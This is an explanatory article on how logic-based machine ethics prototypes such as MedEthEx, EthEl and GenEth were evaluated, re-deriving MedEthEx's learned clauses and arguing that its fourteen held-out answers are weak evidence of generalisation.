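# How logic-based machine ethics prototypes were tested and what the tests could show

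## What are logic-based ethics programs, and how were they usually tested?

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. From the mid-2000s on, a large part of the field relied on logic. A logic-based ethics program reaches moral verdicts by applying explicit rules or logical formulas to a symbolic description of a case. The case might be a patient who refuses treatment, or a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Most of these programs were research prototypes, and some existed only as formal descriptions on paper.

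The input is usually a short list of symbols or numbers. In most projects, a person turns a situation into this list, a step called encoding. The list can only contain items from the program's vocabulary, its fixed set of features, duties or predicates for describing cases. The program applies its rules to the list and returns a verdict, such as "permissible", or the name of the action it ranks highest.

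Suppose a shop wants its customer-service chatbot to answer questions openly without giving away secrets. A builder might write this rule:

disclose(X) ← asked(X), on_file(X), not confidential(X)

The rule is to disclose item X if the customer asked about it, the shop has it on file, and nothing marks it as confidential. Suppose a customer asks whether a phone has a replaceable battery. Someone encodes the case as two facts, asked(battery) and on_file(battery), and the program returns disclose(battery). If they add a third fact, confidential(battery), the program no longer returns disclose(battery).

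The notation comes from answer set programming, a logic language. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recommend it for this work in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* because moral rules tend to have exceptions. The word "not" lets the program assume that no exception applies unless a fact in the case shows otherwise. This is convenient but a little dangerous, because if whoever encodes the case forgets the confidentiality mark, the program treats the item as public and discloses it.

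Other builders used deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission, or the event calculus, which can express what happens when. Each approach is attractive because people can read the rules and trace a verdict back to them. Dyoub and colleagues argue that verifying a machine's ethical behaviour does not justify trusting it unless it can also explain its decisions. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) credit logic-based programs with the same clarity, but note that someone has to formalize all the relevant information by hand and that the programs do best in well-defined settings with fixed assumptions.

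### Rules written by hand and rules learned from answers

In the simplest kind of program, a person writes every rule, translating it from an existing source such as Kant's ethics, the laws of war or the rules of the air. But many moral codes consist of words like "honesty" and "confidentiality", which are too general to determine what to do with a particular customer. Dyoub and colleagues think experts can hardly write rules detailed enough for every situation to which a code applies.

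Their remedy is to learn the missing rules by inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples labelled true or false. Given background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of statements labelled true and a set E⁻ of statements labelled false, the program searches for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻. In machine ethics, an ethicist or a trainer usually supplies the labels. A training case is a case whose approved answer helped to build or tune the rules in this way.

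Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleagues used the method in programs including MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas. Its learner searches for a definition of one relation, supersedes(A1, A2), which holds when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. The cases describe how far each action satisfies or violates certain prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in the case at hand.

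Many projects combine hand-written rules with rules learned from examples. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a program that starts with a hand-written code of ethics. When no rule fits a case, a learning module derives one from examples.

A program that learns its rules still depends on a vocabulary. An inductive logic program normally searches only among rules that fit certain templates, in which the builder lists the predicates that may appear. It can learn that confidentiality outweighs openness, but not that some third consideration matters if no symbol stands for it. Dyoub and colleagues praise the method because it can generalise from few examples, which suits a domain where examples are scarce, but that scarcity also leaves few examples for testing.

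### Sound rules and the right rules

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a program does what its specification says, and validation means showing that the specification is right for the world in which the program will act. The distinction matters here because a rule base can pass verification and still fail validation.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical …*, give a small worked example in which a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The robot's rules take two numbers between 0 and 10, one for the severity of the illness and one for the patient's mental condition, and sort each into three overlapping grades. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a condition such as "severity is high" can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. Nine rules,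 one for each combination of grades, assign a low, medium or high risk of harm. Three more use that risk to decide whether the robot should accept the refusal, try again later or try again now.

For verification, Dyoub and Lisi mapped the twelve rules onto a Petri net, a kind of graph that shows which rule can trigger which, then checked it for missing links, contradictions, circular rules and duplicates, and found none. For validation, they compared the rules with a reference model of the kind domain experts are meant to supply. The reference model included the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, a factor missing from the rules.

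The twelve rules and the reference model differ when a mildly ill, fully clear-headed patient refuses a pill and missing it will cause serious damage over the following months. Under the twelve rules, the computed risk is low and the robot accepts the refusal. Under the reference model, it tries again later. Each rule worked as written, and the structural check could not find the gap because it only examined how the existing rules fit together.

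Even with the missing factor added, the model passed only one of two reference inferences. It reached a degree of 0.72 on the first, where the experts' standard required more than 0.70, but on the second it supported the expected action only to 0.64, below the same threshold. The example shows clearly that a consistent set of rules can still be the wrong set, but it does little more than demonstrate a method. Dyoub and Lisi had restricted the rules to two inputs to keep the example simple, and had so far programmed only the part that computes risk.

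The same example shows two kinds of unseen case. A new combination is one that the program's existing vocabulary can fully describe, such as a patient with high severity and a good mental condition, if nobody had tried the rules on that pairing. An unrepresented case is one whose right answer depends on something the program has no symbol for, such as the long-term harm.

Some requests to the chatbot also involve facts that its program cannot represent. Suppose a man asks for the address to which the shop sent a certain parcel, because he is looking for a former partner who moved away to escape him. The address is on file and nobody has marked it confidential. The program returns "disclose" without any warning, because its vocabulary contains nothing about danger to a third person. A more careful builder would mark all addresses as confidential, but the program would still have other omissions.

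People who call such programs brittle mean this sort of failure. A brittle program tends to fail badly, often without warning, just outside the cases it was built for. A robust program keeps performing acceptably when cases, inputs or surroundings change. To learn about either property, a tester needs cases that did not shape the rules, such as held-out cases, which the builders set aside for testing. Held-out cases written in the program's own vocabulary can test new combinations of its terms quite well. They can't test how the program handles features that the vocabulary cannot express, because whoever encodes a case has already left those features out.

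### Four ways of evaluating an ethics program

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues give the fullest picture of how researchers tested their programs up to 2020. They searched eight databases, followed up related work and selected 49 papers. Each paper had to implement a system or a language for ethical cases, or describe a system in enough detail for someone else to build it. They excluded purely theoretical papers. They then sorted the evaluations into four kinds.

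Researchers test a program by comparing its output with answers that can come from experts, non-experts or the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues have doubts about all three sources. Popular opinion varies between cultures and can be badly wrong; people in large parts of the world once widely agreed that slavery was acceptable. Ethicists disagree among themselves, sometimes about fundamentals. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality, including most lies.

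Verification means proving that the program meets a stated specification. Some researchers derive the proof logically, by hand or with a theorem prover. Others use model checking, which automatically searches every state a modelled program can reach to see whether a stated property always holds. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that verification assumes the specification is correct and widely accepted, and they want further evidence that the system acts as expected in different cases.

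They call an evaluation informal when a program's authors walk through one or more example scenarios, or appeal to "face validity", which means reporting that the results of a few example tasks look reasonable. They add that it is often unclear what "reasonable" means here. Scenarios give a first indication of what a program can do, but they are weak evidence about its failures, because an author who wrote the rules and also picks the scenario has little reason to pick one that breaks them. The last category covers work with no evaluation.

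### How often researchers used each kind

Tolmeijer and colleagues report in their summary that over half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one, and that the rest divided about equally between tests and proofs. A line-by-line count of their classification gives slightly different figures. It has 50 entries, because one paper describes two programs. Of these, 25 have an informal evaluation or none, 15 have tests, 9 have proofs, and one has both tests and proofs.

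Matching this classification with the survey's separate list of techniques shows how logic-based programs in particular fared. In that list, 33 of the 50 entries involve logical reasoning, alone or combined with methods such as learning from examples or numerical optimisation.

| Kind of evaluation | All entries (50) | Entries involving logical reasoning (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Test against outside answers | 15 | 8 |
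| Proof | 9 | 8 |
| Both test and proof | 1 | 0 |
| Informal (scenarios or face validity) | 14 | 11 |
| None | 11 | 6 |

Of the 33 logic-based entries, 17 had an informal evaluation or none, which is close to the share in the field as a whole. Nineteen of the 33 use logical reasoning alone. Eight of these have a proof, and one, a health-care model by Pontier and Hoorn, has a test against outside answers. The other 14 combine logic with another technique, and they have seven such tests and no proofs. Researchers who worked purely in logic mostly proved things about their own rules, which logic makes easy. Most comparisons with other people's judgement came from projects that also used some numerical methods or learning.

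There were only eight tests, and they did not share a standard. Three used experts, one used experts and non-experts together, two used non-experts, and two used laws. The last category is broad, since it includes a robot by Winfield and colleagues whose rules closely follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

The survey also found that only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically, so about three in four needed a person to prepare it. If that person reads the situation, decides which features matter morally and gives each of them a value, they make part of the moral judgement before the program starts. A correct verdict is then partly their achievement, which weakens even a good test result. Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that authors rarely supplied implementation details, let alone source code, so outsiders could seldom rerun a test.

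The field had no benchmarks or standard tasks, few data sets, and no consensus on the correct output. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe separate clusters of researchers who tend to confirm each other's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters. Results from different clusters were therefore hard to compare.

Five years later, Zhong and colleagues reviewed the field and found that nearly 50% of the papers they examined on top-down systems, which start from an ethical theory or a set of rules, had no evaluation of any form. Most papers on bottom-up systems, which learn from examples of human judgement, did include one.

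Much of the apparent decline comes from a difference in definition. Tolmeijer and colleagues count a walk-through of scenarios as an informal evaluation, while Zhong and colleagues don't count it as an evaluation. Of the 30 top-down entries in Tolmeijer and colleagues' older survey, six have no evaluation and nine have an informal one. By the stricter standard, 15 of the 30 have no evaluation, which is nearly the figure in the later survey. The two surveys therefore agree, but they cover many of the same papers, so neither independently confirms the other. These numbers don't show that testing became more or less common among rule-based programs.

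The bottom-up papers have a better testing record, probably just because their researchers already had cases to test against. A researcher who trains a model on thousands of human judgements can check the model against some of them, whereas someone who writes the rules by hand has to collect such judgements separately.

### Reasons for the missing tests

Zhong and colleagues suggest that testing was limited mainly because many programs were unfinished. They see this most often in top-down work, where an author may have formalised a principle but have no running system to test. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that an informal evaluation may be appropriate when the authors are mainly building theory. That seems fair, since a paper that aims to show that a logic can express a Kantian principle needs only one or two examples, not a field trial. The examples become a problem only when someone treats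 them as evidence of how the program would perform in a clinic or on a battlefield.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody agrees on the right answers. Whether a picture shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, but people dispute whether objective moral facts exist and which standard to use for judging a machine. The problem persisted after the first generation of programs. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) lists who is entitled to serve as the moral judge of an artificial agent among its unsettled questions.

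However, this difficulty only partly excuses the lack of testing, and Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves warn against exaggerating it. People rarely face dilemmas like the runaway trolley. In many ordinary situations, laypeople and experts largely agree on what decent behaviour is, so a program limited to those situations could be tested against answers that few would dispute. Builders who demonstrated their programs on famous dilemmas chose the part of ethics where testing is hardest.

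### How reliable the counts are

Both surveys have gaps. When an author had described similar systems in several papers, Tolmeijer and colleagues kept only the most comprehensive one, so a test reported only in another paper could be missing from the count. They sent their draft to 45 researchers whose systems they had classified. Eighteen replied, and twelve of those proposed changes or additional citations, mostly minor. The survey team then changed its classification of six features in four papers. These replies are reassuring about the respondents' systems, but the rest were not checked this way. Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative overview rather than a complete one, concentrated on single agents, and acknowledge that their categories are somewhat subjective. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, note that reviews of the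 work before 2020 tend to leave out agents that learn by reward, an omission that matters for the field as a whole but hardly for logic-based programs.

Which programs count as "logic-based" is open to argument. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify two of the Andersons' programs, W.D. and the medication reminder EthEl, as optimisation, while Dyoub and colleagues describe both as learning their central relation by inductive logic programming. The older survey classifies Winfield's robot as partly logical, and the newer one classifies it as "utility-based". Adding W.D. and EthEl to the logic-based group would leave 19 of 35 without a test or proof. Removing the robot from the original group instead would leave 17 of 32. In both cases, the share stays a little above half.

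A more serious limitation is that neither survey has a category for whether the test cases were held out. A program that reproduced the answers its builders had used to derive its rules would appear in the table as tested, just like a program that got new cases right.

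## What did the tests of the medical adviser and the medication reminder show?

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Chris Armen kept some cases back to test MedEthEx, their adviser on medical dilemmas. The program learned a rule from four cases and then gave the approved answer in fourteen others. The whole example is small enough to check by hand, and doing so makes those fourteen answers look like much weaker evidence that the program could generalise.

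### One dilemma and three duties

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A health-care professional has recommended a treatment to a competent adult patient, who has refused it. The professional can either accept the refusal as final or talk to the patient again to try to change their mind. The options do not include forced treatment.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) uses three of the four duties in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. It leaves out the fourth, to be just. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences, and is free of both outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

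To turn the duties into numbers, the team gave each action a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. In this dilemma the scores work as follows:

- On harm, trying again scores +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, +1 if it will prevent some harm, and 0 if no harm is at stake. Accepting the refusal gets the same number with a minus sign.
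- On benefit, the scores work the same way, but measure how much the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life.
- On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the professional believes that the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if she believes that it is not.

The 18 cases are all the possible combinations of three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy (3 × 3 × 2). The team combined the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level, so a short, severe pain might well get the same score as a milder one that lasts for years.

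### The four training patients

The first training patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. Anderson and colleagues treat this refusal as fully autonomous, so the professional should accept it even though the patient will probably die.

The second patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should still accept his refusal, because so little is at stake.

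The third patient has incurable cancer but has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he is free of it. He refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. The fourth has a large noncancerous growth on his face and refuses simple, safe surgery. Others have rejected him repeatedly, he has resigned himself to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks he is refusing because he is depressed. In both cases the doctor should try again.

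| Training case | Scores for trying again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Scores for accepting | Right answer | Right action minus wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Virus | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

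The program learns from the last column. A positive number means that the duty favours the right action, and a negative number means that it favours the wrong one. In the first case, harm and benefit both strongly favour trying again, but autonomy outweighs them.

### From four answers to four clauses

The four entries in the last column are the positive examples of the relation "supersedes". Swapping the two actions in an example reverses all its signs and produces a negative example, so four patients supply eight examples. The learning program, which uses inductive logic programming, starts from the assumption that every action supersedes every other. It then adds restrictions until none of the negative examples fit, while keeping all the positive ones.

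The result is four clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each of the three differences. One action supersedes another if the differences between them meet all three minimums in at least one clause. A minimum of −4 has no effect, since no difference can be lower than −4.

| Clause | Minimum on harm | Minimum on benefit | Minimum on autonomy | Training case covered | New held-out cases covered |
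|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | +3 | Antibiotic | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Virus | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | −4 | −2 | Chemotherapy | 5 |
| 4 | −4 | +3 | −2 | Facial surgery | 0 |

Clause 3 shows where such minimums come from. The clause has to cover the chemotherapy case (+2, +2, −2) but not the reversed virus case (0, +2, −2). These cases differ only on harm, so the learner had to restrict harm, and it set the minimum at +1. It also had to exclude the reversed antibiotic case (+4, +4, −3), so it set the minimum for autonomy at −2. It did not need to restrict benefit, so it set no minimum there.

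Clause 1 covers all nine fully autonomous refusals, because they are the only cases in which accepting the refusal has a lead of 3 on autonomy. Clause 2 covers the two refusals that are not fully autonomous and involve no harm and at most a moderate loss of benefit. Clause 3 covers the six that are not fully autonomous and involve some or severe harm. Clause 4 covers the three in which the patient would lose a large benefit, but clause 3 already covers two of them and the third is the facial surgery. The first three clauses already cover all fourteen remaining cases, although Anderson and colleagues write that clause 4 covers the last of them.

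In plain English, the professional should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a large loss of benefit. Otherwise she should accept it. For fully autonomous refusals the verdict is always "accept", and for the rest it is:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (facial surgery) |
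| Some harm | Try again | Try again (chemotherapy) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The clauses give exactly one verdict in each of the 18 cases, so the claim that four training cases were enough for the other fourteen is correct.

### How hard were the fourteen cases?

The four training cases and the fourteen held-out ones cover every description that the scales allow, so the test could not include a case that cannot be described on those scales. Anderson and colleagues describe patients in words only for the four training cases. The other fourteen appear as points in a diagram, so nobody had to look at a patient and decide what the numbers should be. Once the ethicists had settled all 18 answers, a table with 18 rows would have performed as well as the learned rule, although the rule has the advantage of being short and readable.

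Simpler rules also do nearly as well:

| Rule | Correct out of all 18 | Correct out of 14 held-out |
|---|---|---|
| The four learned clauses | 18 | 14 |
| If the refusal is not fully autonomous, add the levels of harm and lost benefit (0 to 2 each) and try again at 2 or more; otherwise accept | 17 | 13 |
| Accept if and only if the refusal is fully autonomous | 16 | 13 |
| Always accept | 11 | 9 |

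The third rule ignores harm and benefit. It fails in only two cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous but too little is at stake to justify another attempt. One of these, the virus patient, was in the training set, so a program that had learned only "respect autonomous refusals and challenge the others" would have missed just one held-out case.

Twelve of the fourteen answers also follow from the training cases with hardly any learning. The only assumption needed is that an action which is right in one case remains right if the duties favour it more strongly, which Anderson and colleagues call a "commonsense inference". If the professional should accept a fully autonomous refusal from a man who will die as a result, she should also accept one when less is at stake, and that settles eight cases. The virus patient settles the case in which the treatment would bring no benefit. The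 chemotherapy patient settles three more, in which the harm, the lost benefit or both are greater than in his case.

In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and some or severe harm is at stake but no loss of benefit. Here the program did go beyond its examples and returned "try again" in both cases, matching the approved answers. It could do so because its learner is biased toward restricting as few duties as possible and therefore left benefit unrestricted in clause 3. This is a small success, since a more cautious learner would have left both cases undecided.

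The team took the learned rule as support for W. D. Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them, since under the rule some harm is enough to justify another attempt while a moderate loss of benefit is not. But the second rule in the table treats harm and lost benefit equally, and it also fits all four training cases. It differs from the learned rule in only one of the 18 cases, the one with some harm and no lost benefit. The support for Ross therefore rests only on the ethicists' answer in that case and on the learning program happening to select a rule that gives the same answer.

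Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming because they thought fixed weights could not express how the duties relate, and for their numbers this is right. Let h, b and a be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b must be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so h + b must be less than three quarters of a. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

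The problem comes from the autonomy scale, though, where accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than accepting a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 6 for harm, 3 for benefit and 4 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers. So the example does not really show that ethics of this kind needs logical clauses.

### Who supplied the answers and the ratings?

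The approved answers came from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book on surrogate decisions by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. Buchanan and Brock at least wrote long before the program existed, but the team assumed that bioethicists would agree with the 18 answers and did not poll any. For *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) later put questions from four domains to five ethicists. This dilemma was the most contested of the four, although a majority agreed with the program's answer on every question.

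The ratings are a bigger worry, because moving one rating by a single level can reverse the verdict in 16 of the 18 cases. In 14 of those, changing the autonomy rating is enough. The other two are the refusals that are not fully autonomous but carry so little risk that the professional should accept them, and their verdict changes if she raises the harm from "none" to "some". The two stable cases are fully autonomous refusals with no harm and at most a moderate benefit at stake.

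Irrational fears and values likely to change over time both count as inner constraints on a decision. A doctor who regards the antibiotic patient's religious beliefs as an irrational fear will therefore judge his refusal to be less than fully autonomous and enter +1 instead of +2. The differences in favour of trying again are then +4, +4 and −2, so clause 3 applies and the program returns "try again". Two doctors who disagree about his beliefs would get opposite advice from the same rule, each with a clear explanation.

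MedEthEx helps users rate each duty by asking a series of questions on screen and converting the answers into levels. The questions draw on what ethicists know about this type of dilemma. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they expected health-care workers to have the information needed for the ratings. That may be true, but they report no test of it. An obvious test would have been to have several nurses rate the same patients independently and see how often the program gave them the same advice.

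### Outside the eighteen cases

A real case can match the description of the dilemma but involve harms that the scales don't measure. Suppose a competent adult with infectious tuberculosis lives with two small children and refuses treatment, fully understanding the consequences. The harm scale covers only harm to the patient, so the program ignores the risk to the children and returns "accept", as it does for the man who refuses the antibiotic. Most people would want the doctor to raise the matter at least once more.

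The clauses can also give wrong results for a different choice, even one that the vocabulary can describe. Anderson and colleagues note that three differences, each ranging from −4 to +4, make 729 possible combinations, and the clauses return a result for all of them. Suppose a doctor has already decided to try again and is choosing between a telephone call and a visit. Both score −1 on autonomy and the same on benefit, but the visit is likely to prevent some harm and the call is not. The visit therefore scores 1 higher than the call on preventing harm, which satisfies clause 2. The call scores 1 lower than the visit, which also satisfies clause 2, because the clause's minimum difference for harm is −1. Under the rule, each action supersedes the other.

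This is a minor problem for a program that was only meant to choose between accepting a patient's decision and trying again to change it. Anderson and colleagues describe the space clause 2 covers as somewhat speculative, and their method would tighten the clause if someone supplied a counterexample. But the problem does mean that we can infer little from 18 correct answers about how the same clauses would perform in another setting, such as the one where the Andersons used them next.

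### A reminder that follows the same rule

By 2008 the Andersons had also used the rule in EthEl, a prototype that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. EthEl has to decide when to issue a reminder and, if the patient ignores or refuses it, when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons regarded this dilemma as closely related to the first. The same three duties apply, and notifying the overseer replaces trying again.

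For each medicine, the overseer enters five things:

- the time at which the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could result from not taking it (none, some or considerable)
- the number of hours until that harm would occur
- the greatest benefit to be expected from it
- the number of hours until that benefit would be lost

The program uses these to calculate how the duty levels change over time. As the hours pass, the scores for reminding and notifying rise and the scores for not doing so fall. EthEl reminds the patient when the rule ranks reminding above not reminding. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl notifies the overseer once the rule ranks notifying above not notifying.

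In a made-up example, missing a dose will cause considerable harm (level 2) after ten hours, the level rises evenly, and the patient keeps ignoring reminders. After t hours, notifying scores +0.2t on harm and not notifying scores −0.2t, so the difference is 0.4t. Clause 3 requires a difference of 1, which is reached after two and a half hours. If the medicine prevents no harm but brings a large benefit, which would be lost over the same ten hours, clause 4 requires a difference of 3, and EthEl sends the notification after seven and a half hours. If the benefit is only moderate, the difference never rises above 2, so EthEl never notifies anyone. This pattern seems sensible, because EthEl acts faster when the stakes are higher.

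The exact notification times, however, depend on the minimum difference in harm that clause 3 requires, which the test of MedEthEx could not check. In the 18 cases, the differences in harm are always 0, 2 or 4 in either direction, so clause 3 would have given the same answers with any minimum above 0 and up to 2. In the reminder, levels rise gradually, so the minimum affects when the first notification comes. In the example, it comes after two and a half hours with the minimum of 1, but would come after five hours with a minimum of 2 and after fifteen minutes with a minimum of 0.1. The value of 1 came from the whole-number steps in which the learner set its limits, and no ethicist had approved the resulting waiting time.

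Autonomy raises a related problem. Clauses 3 and 4 apply only if autonomy counts against the intervention by no more than 2, which on MedEthEx's scale means the refusal is not fully autonomous. None of the five inputs concerns the patient's reasons for refusing. So if the old scale carries over unchanged, EthEl has to treat every refusal as less than fully autonomous, or it could never notify anyone. It would treat a patient who carefully decided to stop taking a drug because of its side effects the same as one who is confused. This may be acceptable for a reminder, since the doctor who gets the message can still talk to the patient. But EthEl would lose the distinction that most of MedEthEx's verdicts depend on.

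### The Nao robots

In 2010 the Andersons put the reminder into a Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In Scientific American, Anderson and Anderson (2010) presented it as the first robot to act on an ethical principle. According to Moral Machines' *Machine Ethics in Scientific American* (2010), a blog post about the article, the robot could find and walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient in ordinary language and e-mail the overseer. The robot took the same five inputs as EthEl.

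Running the program on the robot showed that a program of this kind could drive a physical machine, which a walk-through on paper can't do. It didn't test the verdicts further, because the robot used the same rule as before. The Andersons were fairly clear about how far they had got. Their magazine article opens with a robot that settles a dispute between two residents over a television remote control, a scenario they call "still theoretical". Five years later, they wrote that they had implemented the approach in the Nao "at a prototype level".

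The same 2015 paper contains a longer story about EthEl, which is a vision of the near future and not a report of a trial. In the story, the robot makes its rounds in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking puts off his medicine, and the robot accepts the delay. Later a doctor indicates that the resident will soon be in much pain without it. When the resident ignores a second reminder, the robot fetches a nurse. The story shows how the authors wanted such a robot to behave.

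The Andersons later worked with the roboticist Vincent Berenz and increased the number of duties from three to seven, according to their interview for the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists the seven: honouring commitments, staying ready for use, minimising harm, maximising good, avoiding a lack of interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing long immobility. The robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying the overseer and looking for a task.

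The program chooses an action using ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". From these it fills in a table with a score for each action on each duty, then applies the principle to pick an action. In Anderson and colleagues' example, reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments, while all the other actions score −1. Looking for a task is the only action with a positive score for doing good to the patient. The program selects "remind", so in this case honouring a commitment outweighs the possible good of looking for a task.

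Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 combinations, and fewer in practice, because a battery cannot be both low and fully charged. The builders could therefore list every situation the robot can distinguish and ask ethicists about a good sample of them. But ten perceptions describe a person very coarsely. The robot registers the same "refused medication" whether a resident refuses a pill because it made her vomit yesterday or because her favourite programme is on.

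*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presented the approach in a simulated and a real robot. Neither its abstract nor the earlier accounts of EthEl and the Nao mention a trial with patients. Nobody seems to have published a study in which elderly people lived with one of these robots and researchers compared its reminders and notifications with what a nurse would have done. Such a study would test what the 18 cases leave out, especially the timing and the robot's interpretation of what a patient does.

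### The builders' reply

The Andersons would answer much of this by pointing out that they narrowed the problem on purpose. Anderson and colleagues picked medicine because its ethicists agree more than those in other applied fields, and because four duties are easier to manage than Ross's seven. They began with an adviser because a human still makes the decision and can supply the data, and because an adviser can pass a case back when experts disagree. They called the work a proof of concept, meant to show that a machine could find a workable way to settle conflicts between several duties in at least one small domain. *MedEthEx*, a companion paper (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), calls the program a prototype in its subtitle and a first step in its text.

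This narrower claim is a convincing defence of the project. Ross had left conflicts between duties to intuition, and MedEthEx turned a set of intuitions into a rule that anyone can read, apply and dispute. Most of the objections above were possible only because its developers published their numbers, which many builders of such programs did not do. The narrower claim gives less support to anyone who cites the fourteen correct answers as evidence that the program would cope with new patients.

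Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. By that standard, it is doubtful that an autonomous system should handle treatment refusals, and they say that such a system is less likely to be expected to work there. They are more confident about medication reminders, where their five ethicists disagreed less.

They also reply that the rule is provisional, and that the builders refine it if someone finds a case that contradicts it. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people go back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit. If two cases have identical scores but different right answers, Anderson and Anderson say, either the cases differ in some feature that the vocabulary lacks, and the builders add a duty, or one of the scales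 is too coarse, and they add a level.

This is a sensible way to develop a rule, and few other methods make it so easy to see what has to change. However, it depends on somebody noticing the wrong verdict, and it doesn't help with wrong ratings. If a nurse misjudges a patient's autonomy, the system applies the rule correctly to the wrong numbers, and no contradiction arises.

Once an ethicist had objected in the tuberculosis case, the method would work as intended. The tuberculosis patient and the antibiotic patient have the same scores but different right answers, so the builders would add a duty to protect other people. With three levels of harm to others, the 18 possible cases would become 54. The old answers would cover the 18 in which nobody else is at risk, and the team would need ethicists' judgements on the other 36.

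## Did ethicists agree with the verdicts of GenEth?

Ethicists mostly agreed with the verdicts of GenEth, a more general program that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built after MedEthEx. It helps an ethicist work out both the features that matter in a dilemma and a rule for weighing them. The Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, and most of the questions were cases that had been used to build the rules.

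### How GenEth acquires its vocabulary

The builders of MedEthEx fixed its three duties in advance. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that starts with no features. An ethicist names a dilemma and two possible actions, then enters example cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist decides which action is right, which features matter and how strongly each feature is present in each action. GenEth turns every feature into a duty to maximise it (as with respect for autonomy) or minimise it (as with harm). It then derives a rule using the same kind of learning as MedEthEx.

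The main example is a car that can take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. In one case, the driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. In another, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, which the car can tell from the GPS destination, so the car should leave the driver in control.

Suppose the ethicist had described both cases with only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping within the speed limit, each scored −1 or +1. In both cases, taking over would score −1 on autonomy and +1 on the speed limit, and leaving the driver in control would score the reverse. The two cases would have identical descriptions but opposite right answers, and no rule could get both right. GenEth can detect a contradiction like this and so prompt the ethicist to add a feature or widen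 a scale. The published scores do both. They include a feature for preventing harm to people, and a speed scale that runs from −2 to +2:

| Case | Right action | Autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far over the limit, no apparent reason | Take over | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Speeding to a hospital | Leave the driver in control | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Each number is the score of the right action minus the score of the wrong one. With the two original features and the narrow scale, the rows would have been (−2, +2) and (+2, −2), each the negative of the other.

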